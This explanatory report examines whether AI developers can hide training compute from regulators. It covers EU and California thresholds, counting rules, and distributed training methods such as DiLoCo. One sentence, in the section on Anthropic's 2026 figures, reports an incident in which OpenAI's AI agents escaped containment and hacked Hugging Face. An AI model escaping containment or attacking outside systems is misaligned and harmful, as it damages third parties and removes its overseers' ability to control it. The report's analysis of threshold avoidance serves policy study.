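# Hiding the Total Compute of AI Training Runs from Governments: Whether It Can Be Done and Who Would Want To

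## What a government can see of a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used this number to pick out the models they want to watch most closely. When a model's total exceeds a set amount, called the compute threshold, its developer takes on legal duties that do not apply to smaller projects. Such a rule depends on the government being able to find out the total. If a developer spread the work across enough sites, or across computers with enough different owners, officials might see only fragments, each too small to attract attention. Writers on AI policy disagree about how far this is possible and who would have reason to attempt it.

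In autumn 2024, the American writer Dean Ball published *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. The governor of California had recently vetoed SB 1047, a bill that relied on a compute threshold, and Ball doubted that thresholds would last as a tool of regulation. He wrote that training a model across many data centres could make a developer's runs "less legible to the state" by hiding their total compute. He did not worry much about OpenAI or another leading company doing this in the market at the time, but he asked, "what if some other actor did?" Ball conceded that the scenario might never become feasible, since nobody knew, for instance, whether a run could span data centres owned by different companies.

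Ball's phrase "decentralized training" covers two arrangements. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a single run across distant data centres, which it may well own. In decentralised training in the narrower sense, many parties contribute computers and central control is weak or absent. A government that wants to know the size of a run can ask the coordinating organisation in the first case, but may have nobody to ask in the second.

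### Training, chips and operations

A modern AI model is a neural network, in practice a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its weights determine which token it predicts next. Training begins with weights that predict nothing useful. A program feeds the model a batch of text and compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have reduced the error, adjusts the weights, and repeats the process with the next batch. The long opening phase, pretraining, uses a huge body of general text. Later phases, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, improve the model at particular kinds of task. A training run comprises all the computation that produces or improves the weights, although laws and researchers differ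 on how much of the later work to count.

The adjustments consist of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are multiplications and additions of numbers with a fractional part. Developers carry them out on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). A large model needs thousands of these chips, which divide the weights or the text among them and keep exchanging results. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any set of chips that works as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. It adds that AI clusters usually sit inside one large data centre because communication over distance is inefficient. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) likewise reports that developers of large language models have historically used tightly connected GPUs in a single building.

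FLOP, an amount of computation, is easily confused with FLOP per second, a speed. Legal thresholds for models refer to the amount. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares this amount to the distance a car has travelled. A modest cluster can reach a large total if it runs for long enough, just as a slow car can cover a long distance.

For a language model the total follows, approximately, from two numbers. When the model processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards costs about twice as much, so four more. With N weights and D training tokens, training compute C comes to roughly

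C = 6ND

The formula leaves out some smaller items. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, N is the number of weights used.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the startup Prime Intellect with 10 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × 10^10 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Thirty independent providers lent the computers, in five countries on three continents, and at most 112 Nvidia H100 chips ran at once. This removes one of Ball's doubts, at least at a small scale, by showing that a run can span machines with different owners. But the location of the machines doesn't affect the calculation, and anyone who reads the report can work out the total because Prime Intellect published both N and D. It also put up a public dashboard during the run. Outsiders have much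 less to go on when a developer trains in a single building and keeps its token count secret.

Someone who knows neither N nor D can estimate the total compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. An H100 manages at most about 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and Jaghouar and colleagues achieved between 36 and 41 per cent of the theoretical maximum with theirs. At 40 per cent, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Most hopes of governing AI through compute start from the fact that somebody has to buy, house and power those chips.

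### Legibility and visibility

The word "legible", as Ball uses it, comes from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), where it describes the condition that lets officials identify, measure and compare the things they want to govern. On Scott's account, states had to create that condition by imposing permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers, because a tax collector could do little with a village whose holdings and units only the villagers understood. This simplified what officials saw, since they now looked at the register instead of the village. Scott gives the example of a French tax on doors and windows, which let assessors estimate the size of a house without going inside. People responded by building houses with fewer doors and windows.

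A compute threshold is much like that tax. It uses the number of operations as a proxy for what a model can do, which is much harder to assess from outside, and a developer who dislikes the consequences has a reason to change or obscure the number that officials count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends the threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. Training compute does not track every risk, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount needed for a given ability.

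The nearest term in the literature on AI is "visibility", which Sastry and colleagues define as the ability to track and assess the development and use of advanced AI. It is narrower than Scott's idea, which also covers standardising things so that officials can compare them, but the two overlap for training compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, because of four properties. Compute is detectable, because training at scale often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. It is excludable, because a government can keep a physical chip out of someone's hands, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. It is also quantifiable, and a small number of firms dominate several key steps in its supply chain, including chip design, fabrication and the production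 of the lithography machines that fabrication depends on.

Of these properties, quantifiability needs the most care. Sastry and colleagues write that computational power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". A developer can easily measure its own run and report the result, but verifying that report requires someone else to have access to the chips, the logs or the training data. Detectability has a similar limit. An inspector can detect a large data centre, which is evidence of capacity, but cannot tell from the building how its owner used that capacity or whether the same run also used chips elsewhere.

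*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that training thresholds will work only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and the models developers can train below the threshold remain harmless. Better algorithms threaten the second condition even if every run stays in one place. Training spread across several sites affects the first. Jack Clark (2024) made much the same observation in *Import AI 393* when INTELLECT-1 came out, writing that many ideas in AI policy assume that "centralized blobs of compute" will define the frontier.

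### Rules that turn on total compute

The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses two compute thresholds, the lower of which is 10^23 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above that figure helps to identify a model that can generate language, images or video as "general-purpose". Its provider (the Act's term for the company responsible) then has to meet basic obligations such as technical documentation. INTELLECT-1 used less compute than even this lower threshold.

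The heavier duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, about 170 times the compute of INTELLECT-1. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model against theft and attack.

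Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies this early notice on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. The provider may argue in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission may reject that argument, and it may also designate a model that nobody has reported.

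That last power makes the European rule less dependent on the compute figure. Crossing the 10^25 threshold creates a presumption, but the Commission can reach the same classification based on a model's capabilities or impact. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria, also allows it to gauge compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. A provider that concealed its total would avoid the automatic trigger, but the Commission could still classify the model because of what it can do.

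California set its threshold ten times higher in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which it enacted in September 2025. The law covers "frontier models", meaning broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its analysis *SB 53*, traces the bill to the veto of SB 1047, after which the governor convened a working group to draw up a policy framework. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

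A developer's duties above that line depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, giving details such as the release date, the intended uses and a means of contact. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates has annual revenue above $500 million, must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These large developers also publish summaries of their risk assessments and send the state regular summaries about models they use internally.

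An obscure company that crossed 10^26 operations would therefore have fewer duties under California's act than a market leader, one of the few companies that train the most capable models and that governments already know. The legislature chose this to reduce the burden on smaller firms. In the act's opening findings, it acknowledged that Ball's "some other actor" is possible, since models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, but it left any further rules for later legislation.

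The oldest of these thresholds, set by President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, is no longer in force. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies on models above 10^26 operations, covering their training activities, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that the order also required reports on any single data centre with 100-gigabit-per-second networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A site of that size running at full theoretical speed would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or less than twelve days. Fenwick also points to a clause under which the 10^26 threshold applied only if the training took place in one such data centre. A run of equal size spread over several smaller sites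 fell outside that clause, even if nobody hid anything.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal policy in December 2026 centres on access to models. An executive order of June 2026 calls for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release, and says it does not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model...* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, since the Commerce Department has also used export controls to make a developer withdraw models. Early access helps the government test what a model can do, but it is a poor way to learn how much compute was used to train it. Even an official with the complete weights has only N in the formula, because the figure for D stays with the developer.

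### Who supplies the number

In the European procedure, the provider estimates its own compute, decides whether it has crossed the threshold and reports the result. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notification under the Commission's 2025 guidelines includes the estimate and the method behind it. A regulator can check the method for errors of reasoning but cannot tell from the document whether the provider left out a month of training.

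California receives less information, because the transparency report that SB 53 requires has no entry for compute. The state therefore has no routine way of learning how close a developer has come to 10^26 operations, and it relies on developers to recognise that the law applies to them. The act does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also provides for reports from employees, who may well know the size of a run even when no official does.

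Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, where the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and without a legal mandate. Ansari found that all three rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. They also could not rule out that someone had circumvented a threshold, for instance by distributing the training "across reporting boundaries".

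The European position has become stronger since Ansari's survey appeared in April 2026. From 2 August 2026 the European Commission can demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks, have a model taken off the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. These powers make it riskier for a company to file a false report. They work best on the companies with which the Commission's AI Office has been in regular talks since 2025. The AI Office cannot send a request for information to a developer that has never notified anyone until it discovers that the developer exists.

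A technical check would have to get the number from a source other than the developer. Cloud companies already hold part of it, because they record how many chips each customer used and for how long for billing. Ansari classes these records as usable today, with the drawback that each company sees only its own customers and nobody sees the machines a developer owns. Rules that require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities have the same problem when a customer uses several companies.

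The most direct solution would be a chip that keeps a trustworthy count of its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them poorly protected against an owner who wants to falsify the readings. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop purpose-built meters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. Even with a meter on each chip, somebody would still have to identify which chips had worked on the same model and add their readings together.

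California's legislature anticipated the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under them. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

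## What counts as total compute, and what counts as hiding it

A model's total training compute depends on which operations are counted. This choice mattered little when the European Union was drafting its AI Act, because pretraining then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates how much compute developers use. Developers have since put more of their compute into later stages of training and into preparing data. Two people with the same records can now reach different totals for the same model, and unless the rules define which operations count, it is hard to say that a developer has hidden the total.

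### Which operations to count

Everyone counts pretraining, but its compute can be estimated in two ways. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes hardware-based estimates, which start from the chips, from parameter-based ones such as the formula 6ND. The results can differ because chips often repeat work. To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results while the model processes a token and recalculate them when adjusting the weights. If the developer recalculates all of them, each weight takes part in eight operations per token instead of six, so 6ND becomes 8ND. A run that comes to 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula would then take almost 1.07 × 10^25 on the chips, which is over the European threshold of 10^25.

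Compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the total in both Europe and California. California's enacted law, *CA SB53*, also counts compute used for any other material modifications by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training the second model, called a reward model, also takes compute, and Epoch AI complains that regulators leave it out of their counts.

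In a 2025 essay written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI objects mainly that a single total counts every operation as equally useful. Its chief example is reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while o1, which had this training, scored 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50 to 95 per cent. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. It thinks that using the same compute for further pretraining would have made almost no difference.

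OpenAI had published neither fact, and part of the gain came from o1 using more compute when it answers, which isn't training. Still, the example shows how a total can mislead. If reasoning training raised a model's total from 9 × 10^24 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would stay under the European threshold even though its abilities had changed a great deal. Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and thought it might soon make up most of the total.

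The rules differ more over synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for another model to learn from. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include an annex on training compute, and PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count the compute they use to generate such data. SB 53 doesn't mention it, and President Biden's order left it out. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating the data took about a quarter of the pretraining budget, although Epoch AI regards that as an extreme case. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a developer using another company's model may not know how many operations it took to generate the text. Some developers now use models to generate whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and it is even less clear how to count the compute for those.

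Developers also train models that they never release. They may abandon a run that has gone wrong, or train several versions and keep the best. According to PPC Land, the European count covers compute that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters. That seems to exclude an abandoned run, which never changed the finished model's weights. According to an earlier PPC Land report, the Commission also dates a model's lifecycle from the start of its large pretraining run, which suggests that preliminary experiments are excluded too. SB 53 refers only to the original run and later changes to the model, so it probably excludes both as well.

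Many companies avoid pretraining by starting from a model that someone else has released. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* that, under the Commission's guidelines, such a company generally becomes a provider in its own right only if its additional training uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, a fixed threshold applies instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

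The EU applies a stricter rule to smaller copies of a large model. A developer can make such a copy by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher", or by quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider must include the original model's compute when it works out whether the copy is general-purpose. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on a model, so a firm that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's very large model has no duties under the law.

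### Proposals for a stricter count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting far more than either law does. The first of its seven principles is that a developer should count all the compute it uses to develop a model, including compute for teacher models, data preparation and discarded versions. The paper allows two exemptions. A developer may leave out the compute behind free resources that others have published, because it is often impossible to trace and anyone can use those resources. It may also leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the threshold doesn't discourage safety work. Where exact numbers are unavailable, the developer may estimate them, for instance from the price it paid for another company's output.

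Under the remaining principles, regulators should require an itemised report that an auditor can check, set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and update the rules regularly. Two thresholds are harder to get around than one because text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while text written by models is cheap but does take compute.

Casper and colleagues worry mainly about incentives. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending in 2024 that developers leave out repeated operations and discarded versions, because this would encourage a developer near the threshold to move as much work as possible into the exempt categories. However, a failed run may contribute nothing to the finished model, and counting it will make a clumsy developer look more dangerous than a skilled one. A broader count also gives auditors more records to trace, and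 Casper and colleagues accept that some items, such as basic research that benefits several models, will never have an obvious place in it.

The exemption for free resources also needs a safeguard, because a developer could otherwise publish a half-finished model and then treat it as a free resource. Casper and colleagues suggest counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the project began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer. Crowdsourced projects have no such partnership, and the paper leaves them to future detailed standards. Its proposal therefore doesn't yet cover decentralised training, where a government may have nobody to ask.

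Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would adjust the total for techniques that produce more capability per operation. They recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about ten times when a developer reuses an existing model, for example through distillation. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might then count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP. They recommend allowing for a saving of 20 to 76 per cent when a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They would also take account of inference compute, the operations a finished model performs to answer a question. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can often make up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute.

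The adjusted number would be closer to the model's ability, which is what regulators care about, but it would be an estimate rather than a measurement. Two engineers with the same logs could agree on the number of operations and still disagree about whether distillation had saved a factor of three or of ten. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute, a saving of about thirtyfold. Inference compute is also difficult to include, because nobody knows during training how much of it users will later pay for.

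Their rule for fine-tuning already looks out of date. They calculated that fine-tuning raises a language model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original training compute, so they advised the United States to count it only above 15 per cent. If Epoch AI is right about o1, that model's reasoning training was well below that level and had a much larger effect. Europe and California both require a developer to count all the fine-tuning of its own model, which is simpler and, on this evidence, safer.

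### One project, three totals

An invented project shows how much the total depends on what is counted. A company pretrained a model with 150 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, which took 6 × (1.5 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. To produce some of that text, the company downloaded another developer's open model, with 90 billion parameters, used it to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept the best. Generating text takes only about two operations per weight per token, because the weights don't change, so this step used 2 × (9 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. An earlier attempt at pretraining had failed after 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. After pretraining, the company fine-tuned the model, applied reinforcement learning and trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

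| Item (in units of 10^24 FLOP) | Training stages only | Commission's guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | 0.1 | 0.1 | exempt |
| Generating synthetic data | not counted | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Failed pretraining run | not counted | not counted | 1.5 |
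| **Total** | **8.5** | **10.3** | **11.7** |

The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10 in these units. The narrow count is 15 per cent below the threshold, and the other two are above it. The middle column assumes that the European count excludes the failed run, but including it would only raise a total already above the threshold.

None of the three totals includes the compute that the other developer spent training its open model. Epoch AI distinguishes training on text that a model generates from distillation proper, in which the student model learns from the numerical scores that the teacher model assigns to possible next tokens. If the company had used distillation proper, it might have to add the teacher's training compute under the European rules, and its total could easily double.

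### Deception, secrecy, avoidance and disagreement

Suppose this company doesn't notify the European Commission. Whether it has hidden anything depends on what it believes its total compute is and what the law requires it to disclose. If its engineers have calculated that the total under the guidelines is 10.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its managers decide to say nothing or to report 8.5 × 10^24, the company is deceiving the Commission, because it knows the Commission is legally entitled to be told.

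If the engineers sincerely believed that synthetic data didn't count, they would have misunderstood the rule, and the Commission could correct them without having to uncover any secret operations. Such honest disagreements over the count will be common as long as the rules are vague about items such as reward models and practice environments.

The company might also have anticipated the problem and generated less synthetic data, so that its total, as counted under the guidelines, was 9.5 × 10^24. It would then have stayed below the threshold lawfully, just as French householders lowered their tax by building with fewer windows. Lawmakers may dislike this result and change the rule, but better inspection would not help because the company's figure is correct.

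None of these cases depends on whether the public knows the total. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to publish it, and many don't. Our World in Data, a research publication, reported in December 2026 that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models.

A developer can keep something from the public and still show it to an overseer. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. METR could state that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the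 redacted evidence. METR is not a regulator, but a government could make the same arrangement for training compute, which would let developers keep it secret from competitors without preventing oversight.

It is harder to judge a developer that knows a rule has several readings and picks the one that keeps it below the threshold. If it discloses what it left out, the regulator can object, and the matter remains a disagreement. If it conceals the omission because it expects an objection, it has moved towards deception. But a provider that believes it is below 10^25 FLOP files no notification, so nobody sees its method. Europe partly remedies this by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to document its training compute and supply the documentation to the AI Office on request. California has nothing similar, so the itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would make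 the most difference there.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, gave a narrow count when it reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 had cost less than $6 million to train. Casper and colleagues call such figures misleadingly low, because DeepSeek improved the model by distillation from another of its models, R1, and left out the cost of training R1. DeepSeek's report did say that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many readers still took it for the price of the whole project. DeepSeek was addressing the public and no legal threshold was at stake, so the episode is evidence of how much a narrow count can mislead people, but not of a regulator being deceived.

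The location of the chips does not decide any of these cases, so Ball's argument holds only if a run can be scattered and scattering it makes a false or missing figure harder to detect.

### Anthropic's figures of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made a similar statement the same day. Developers normally keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish accepted that publishing them put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*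 (2026). In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already described how the company divides its compute among different uses.

Until December, the public did not know the totals. There is no evidence that Anthropic had given any regulator a false figure or failed to send a required notice. Outsiders had guessed too high, which is also evidence against concealment, because a developer trying to escape a threshold would want them to guess too low. There is also no sign that Anthropic kept its models small because of the law. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and the company has argued for a lower threshold.

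Exactly what Anthropic counted is less certain. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification from McCandlish that the figure covers reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. That settles two of the disputed items, but not synthetic data, teacher models or discarded runs. In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of leading models from public information, speculated that one of the Claude models had learned partly from a larger one. If so, its total could accurately be reported as below 10^26 by Anthropic's count and above it by that of Casper and colleagues.

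Nesov also revised an earlier estimate of his own, for reasons that show how uncertain such estimates are. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models each took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in pretraining, on about 50,000 H100 chips. He now thought that 25,000 chips was more likely, and that Anthropic had stored numbers in 16 bits instead of 8. Chips perform roughly half as many 16-bit operations in the same time. Together, these changes cut his estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. The law counts operations equally whatever their precision, so an observer who correctly identified the hardware but not the precision could still be wrong by a factor of two.

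These figures matter for thresholds even though nobody was deceived. Our World in Data reports that the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than a ninth of that, if the estimate for Astra is not too high. In California, a model below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, and its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it, however capable it is. Anthropic as a company may well remain covered, since "most" allows exceptions and Nesov suspects that its Mythos and Fable models took more. Europe's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is much less affected, because a model can use considerably less than 10^26 and still exceed it.

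One incident may already have shown the gap in California's law. OpenAI's AI agents escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blamed the reliance on 10^26 operations alone, according to IT之家. State officials cannot lower the number on their own, because the legislature removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The state government has since recommended baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing at every stage of training, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*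 (2026). Such standards would depend less on how anyone counts compute.

Other measures also have gaps. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that developers should each set limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss is a better indicator of ability than the number of operations because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But it describes the model at the end of pretraining, so it misses the effect of reinforcement learning, a stage that Epoch AI found a simple total of compute undervalues.

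On LessWrong, backslashN concluded that the figures are bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, smaller, unmonitored clusters may be enough to train dangerous ones. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. In his example, Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods developed since then cut the requirement to a third, so a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it.

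## Training in many places: distributed and decentralised runs

Jakub Kryś, Yashvardhan Sharma and Janet Egan wrote *Distributed and Decentralised Training* partly because policy discussions kept confusing distributed training with decentralised training. They sort training runs by how many places hold the chips and how many parties supply them, and name an example model for each combination they could find.

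| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| **One party** | Grok 3 (centralised) | GPT-4.5 (distributed) |
| **Many parties** | no known example | INTELLECT-1 (decentralised) |

xAI trained Grok 3 on chips in a single place. OpenAI used several data centres for GPT-4.5 but coordinated the work itself. INTELLECT-1 ran on chips that many contributors lent from many places. Engineers used to call any training on more than one GPU "distributed", but every large model now needs many GPUs, so Kryś and colleagues reserve the word for runs that span distant sites.

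The grid counts contributors, but their written definition of decentralised training also requires that no central organisation coordinates the run. INTELLECT-1 fits the grid better than the definition, because Prime Intellect organised the run and, according to *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), admitted only contributors on an approved list. Central control can mean a server that merges everyone's work or an organisation that assigns tasks and keeps track of the machines. In 2025, Kryś and colleagues knew of no fully decentralised training protocol, although several startups were aiming for one.

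Leading companies already spread their runs over several sites, mainly because of electricity. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Permits and power on that scale are hard to get in one place. Google used several data centres for Gemini 1.5, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, but neither has published the distances between its sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), Microsoft, Google and others are building gigawatt-scale data centres with fast links between them, which would let a company split a 10-gigawatt run into ten blocks.

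So a company that owns its sites and the cables between them can split even a frontier training run across those sites. This is harder with ordinary internet connections and other people's chips.

### Why the chips exchange data constantly

A training program uses each batch of text to compute a correction for every weight in the model, and the list of these corrections is called the gradient. To train on more chips, developers usually use data parallelism, in which each of many groups of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different share of the batch. Each group gets a different gradient, so the groups average their gradients before changing any weights, which keeps the copies identical.

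The groups average after every batch, and each time they have to send and receive as much data as the model itself contains. Epoch AI calculated that a single exchange for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days over a typical home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The training involved about 235,000 exchanges, so at that speed the run would last about 5,000 years.

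Faster connections help, but they would have to be very fast. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) simulated training a 405-billion-parameter model across separate sites in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. With ordinary data parallelism, the sites needed a connection of about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, more than 5,000 times the speed of the home connection in Epoch AI's example.

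### Training copies apart and merging them

Low-communication training avoids most of these exchanges by letting the copies differ for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known version, *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication). Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own portion of the text. The chips at each site train their copy for several hundred batches without contacting the other sites. Each site then calculates how much each weight has changed since the round began, and the sites average these changes. A second program uses the average to update a shared copy, from which all the sites start the next round.

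Suppose one weight was 0.50 after the last merger, and two sites have since moved it to 0.56 and 0.60. The average movement is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the shared weight to 0.58. DiLoCo adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the weight has been rising for several rounds, momentum pushes it further up. Douillard and colleagues found that adding momentum worked better than simple averaging.

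In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight groups of chips trained a model of 150 million parameters, merging their copies every 500 steps, or 128 times over 64,000 steps. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model's predictions of text are, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of compute reached 15.30, although it exchanged data 500 times as often.

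Douillard and colleagues reached a lower perplexity than both, 14.72, by using the same compute for eight times as many consecutive updates to a single copy, but the training took eight times as long. The copies could also train for quite long without contact, as merging them every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent.

These models were tiny, the largest having 400 million parameters. DiLoCo greatly reduced the total amount of data sent, but the sites still sent everything at once when they merged, so they briefly needed a fast connection and the chips stood idle until the exchange was over. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) merged the model one part at a time, let the chips continue training during each exchange, and rounded the numbers that the sites exchanged from 32 bits to four. They found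 that the rounding caused no loss of quality.

Together these changes cut the necessary connection speed about a hundredfold. In simulations of models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, connections of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300. Larger models did not need faster connections and could even use slower ones, because the computing time per step grows faster than the amount of data to exchange. In their training experiments, however, Douillard and colleagues used only two copies of each model and at most 4 billion parameters.

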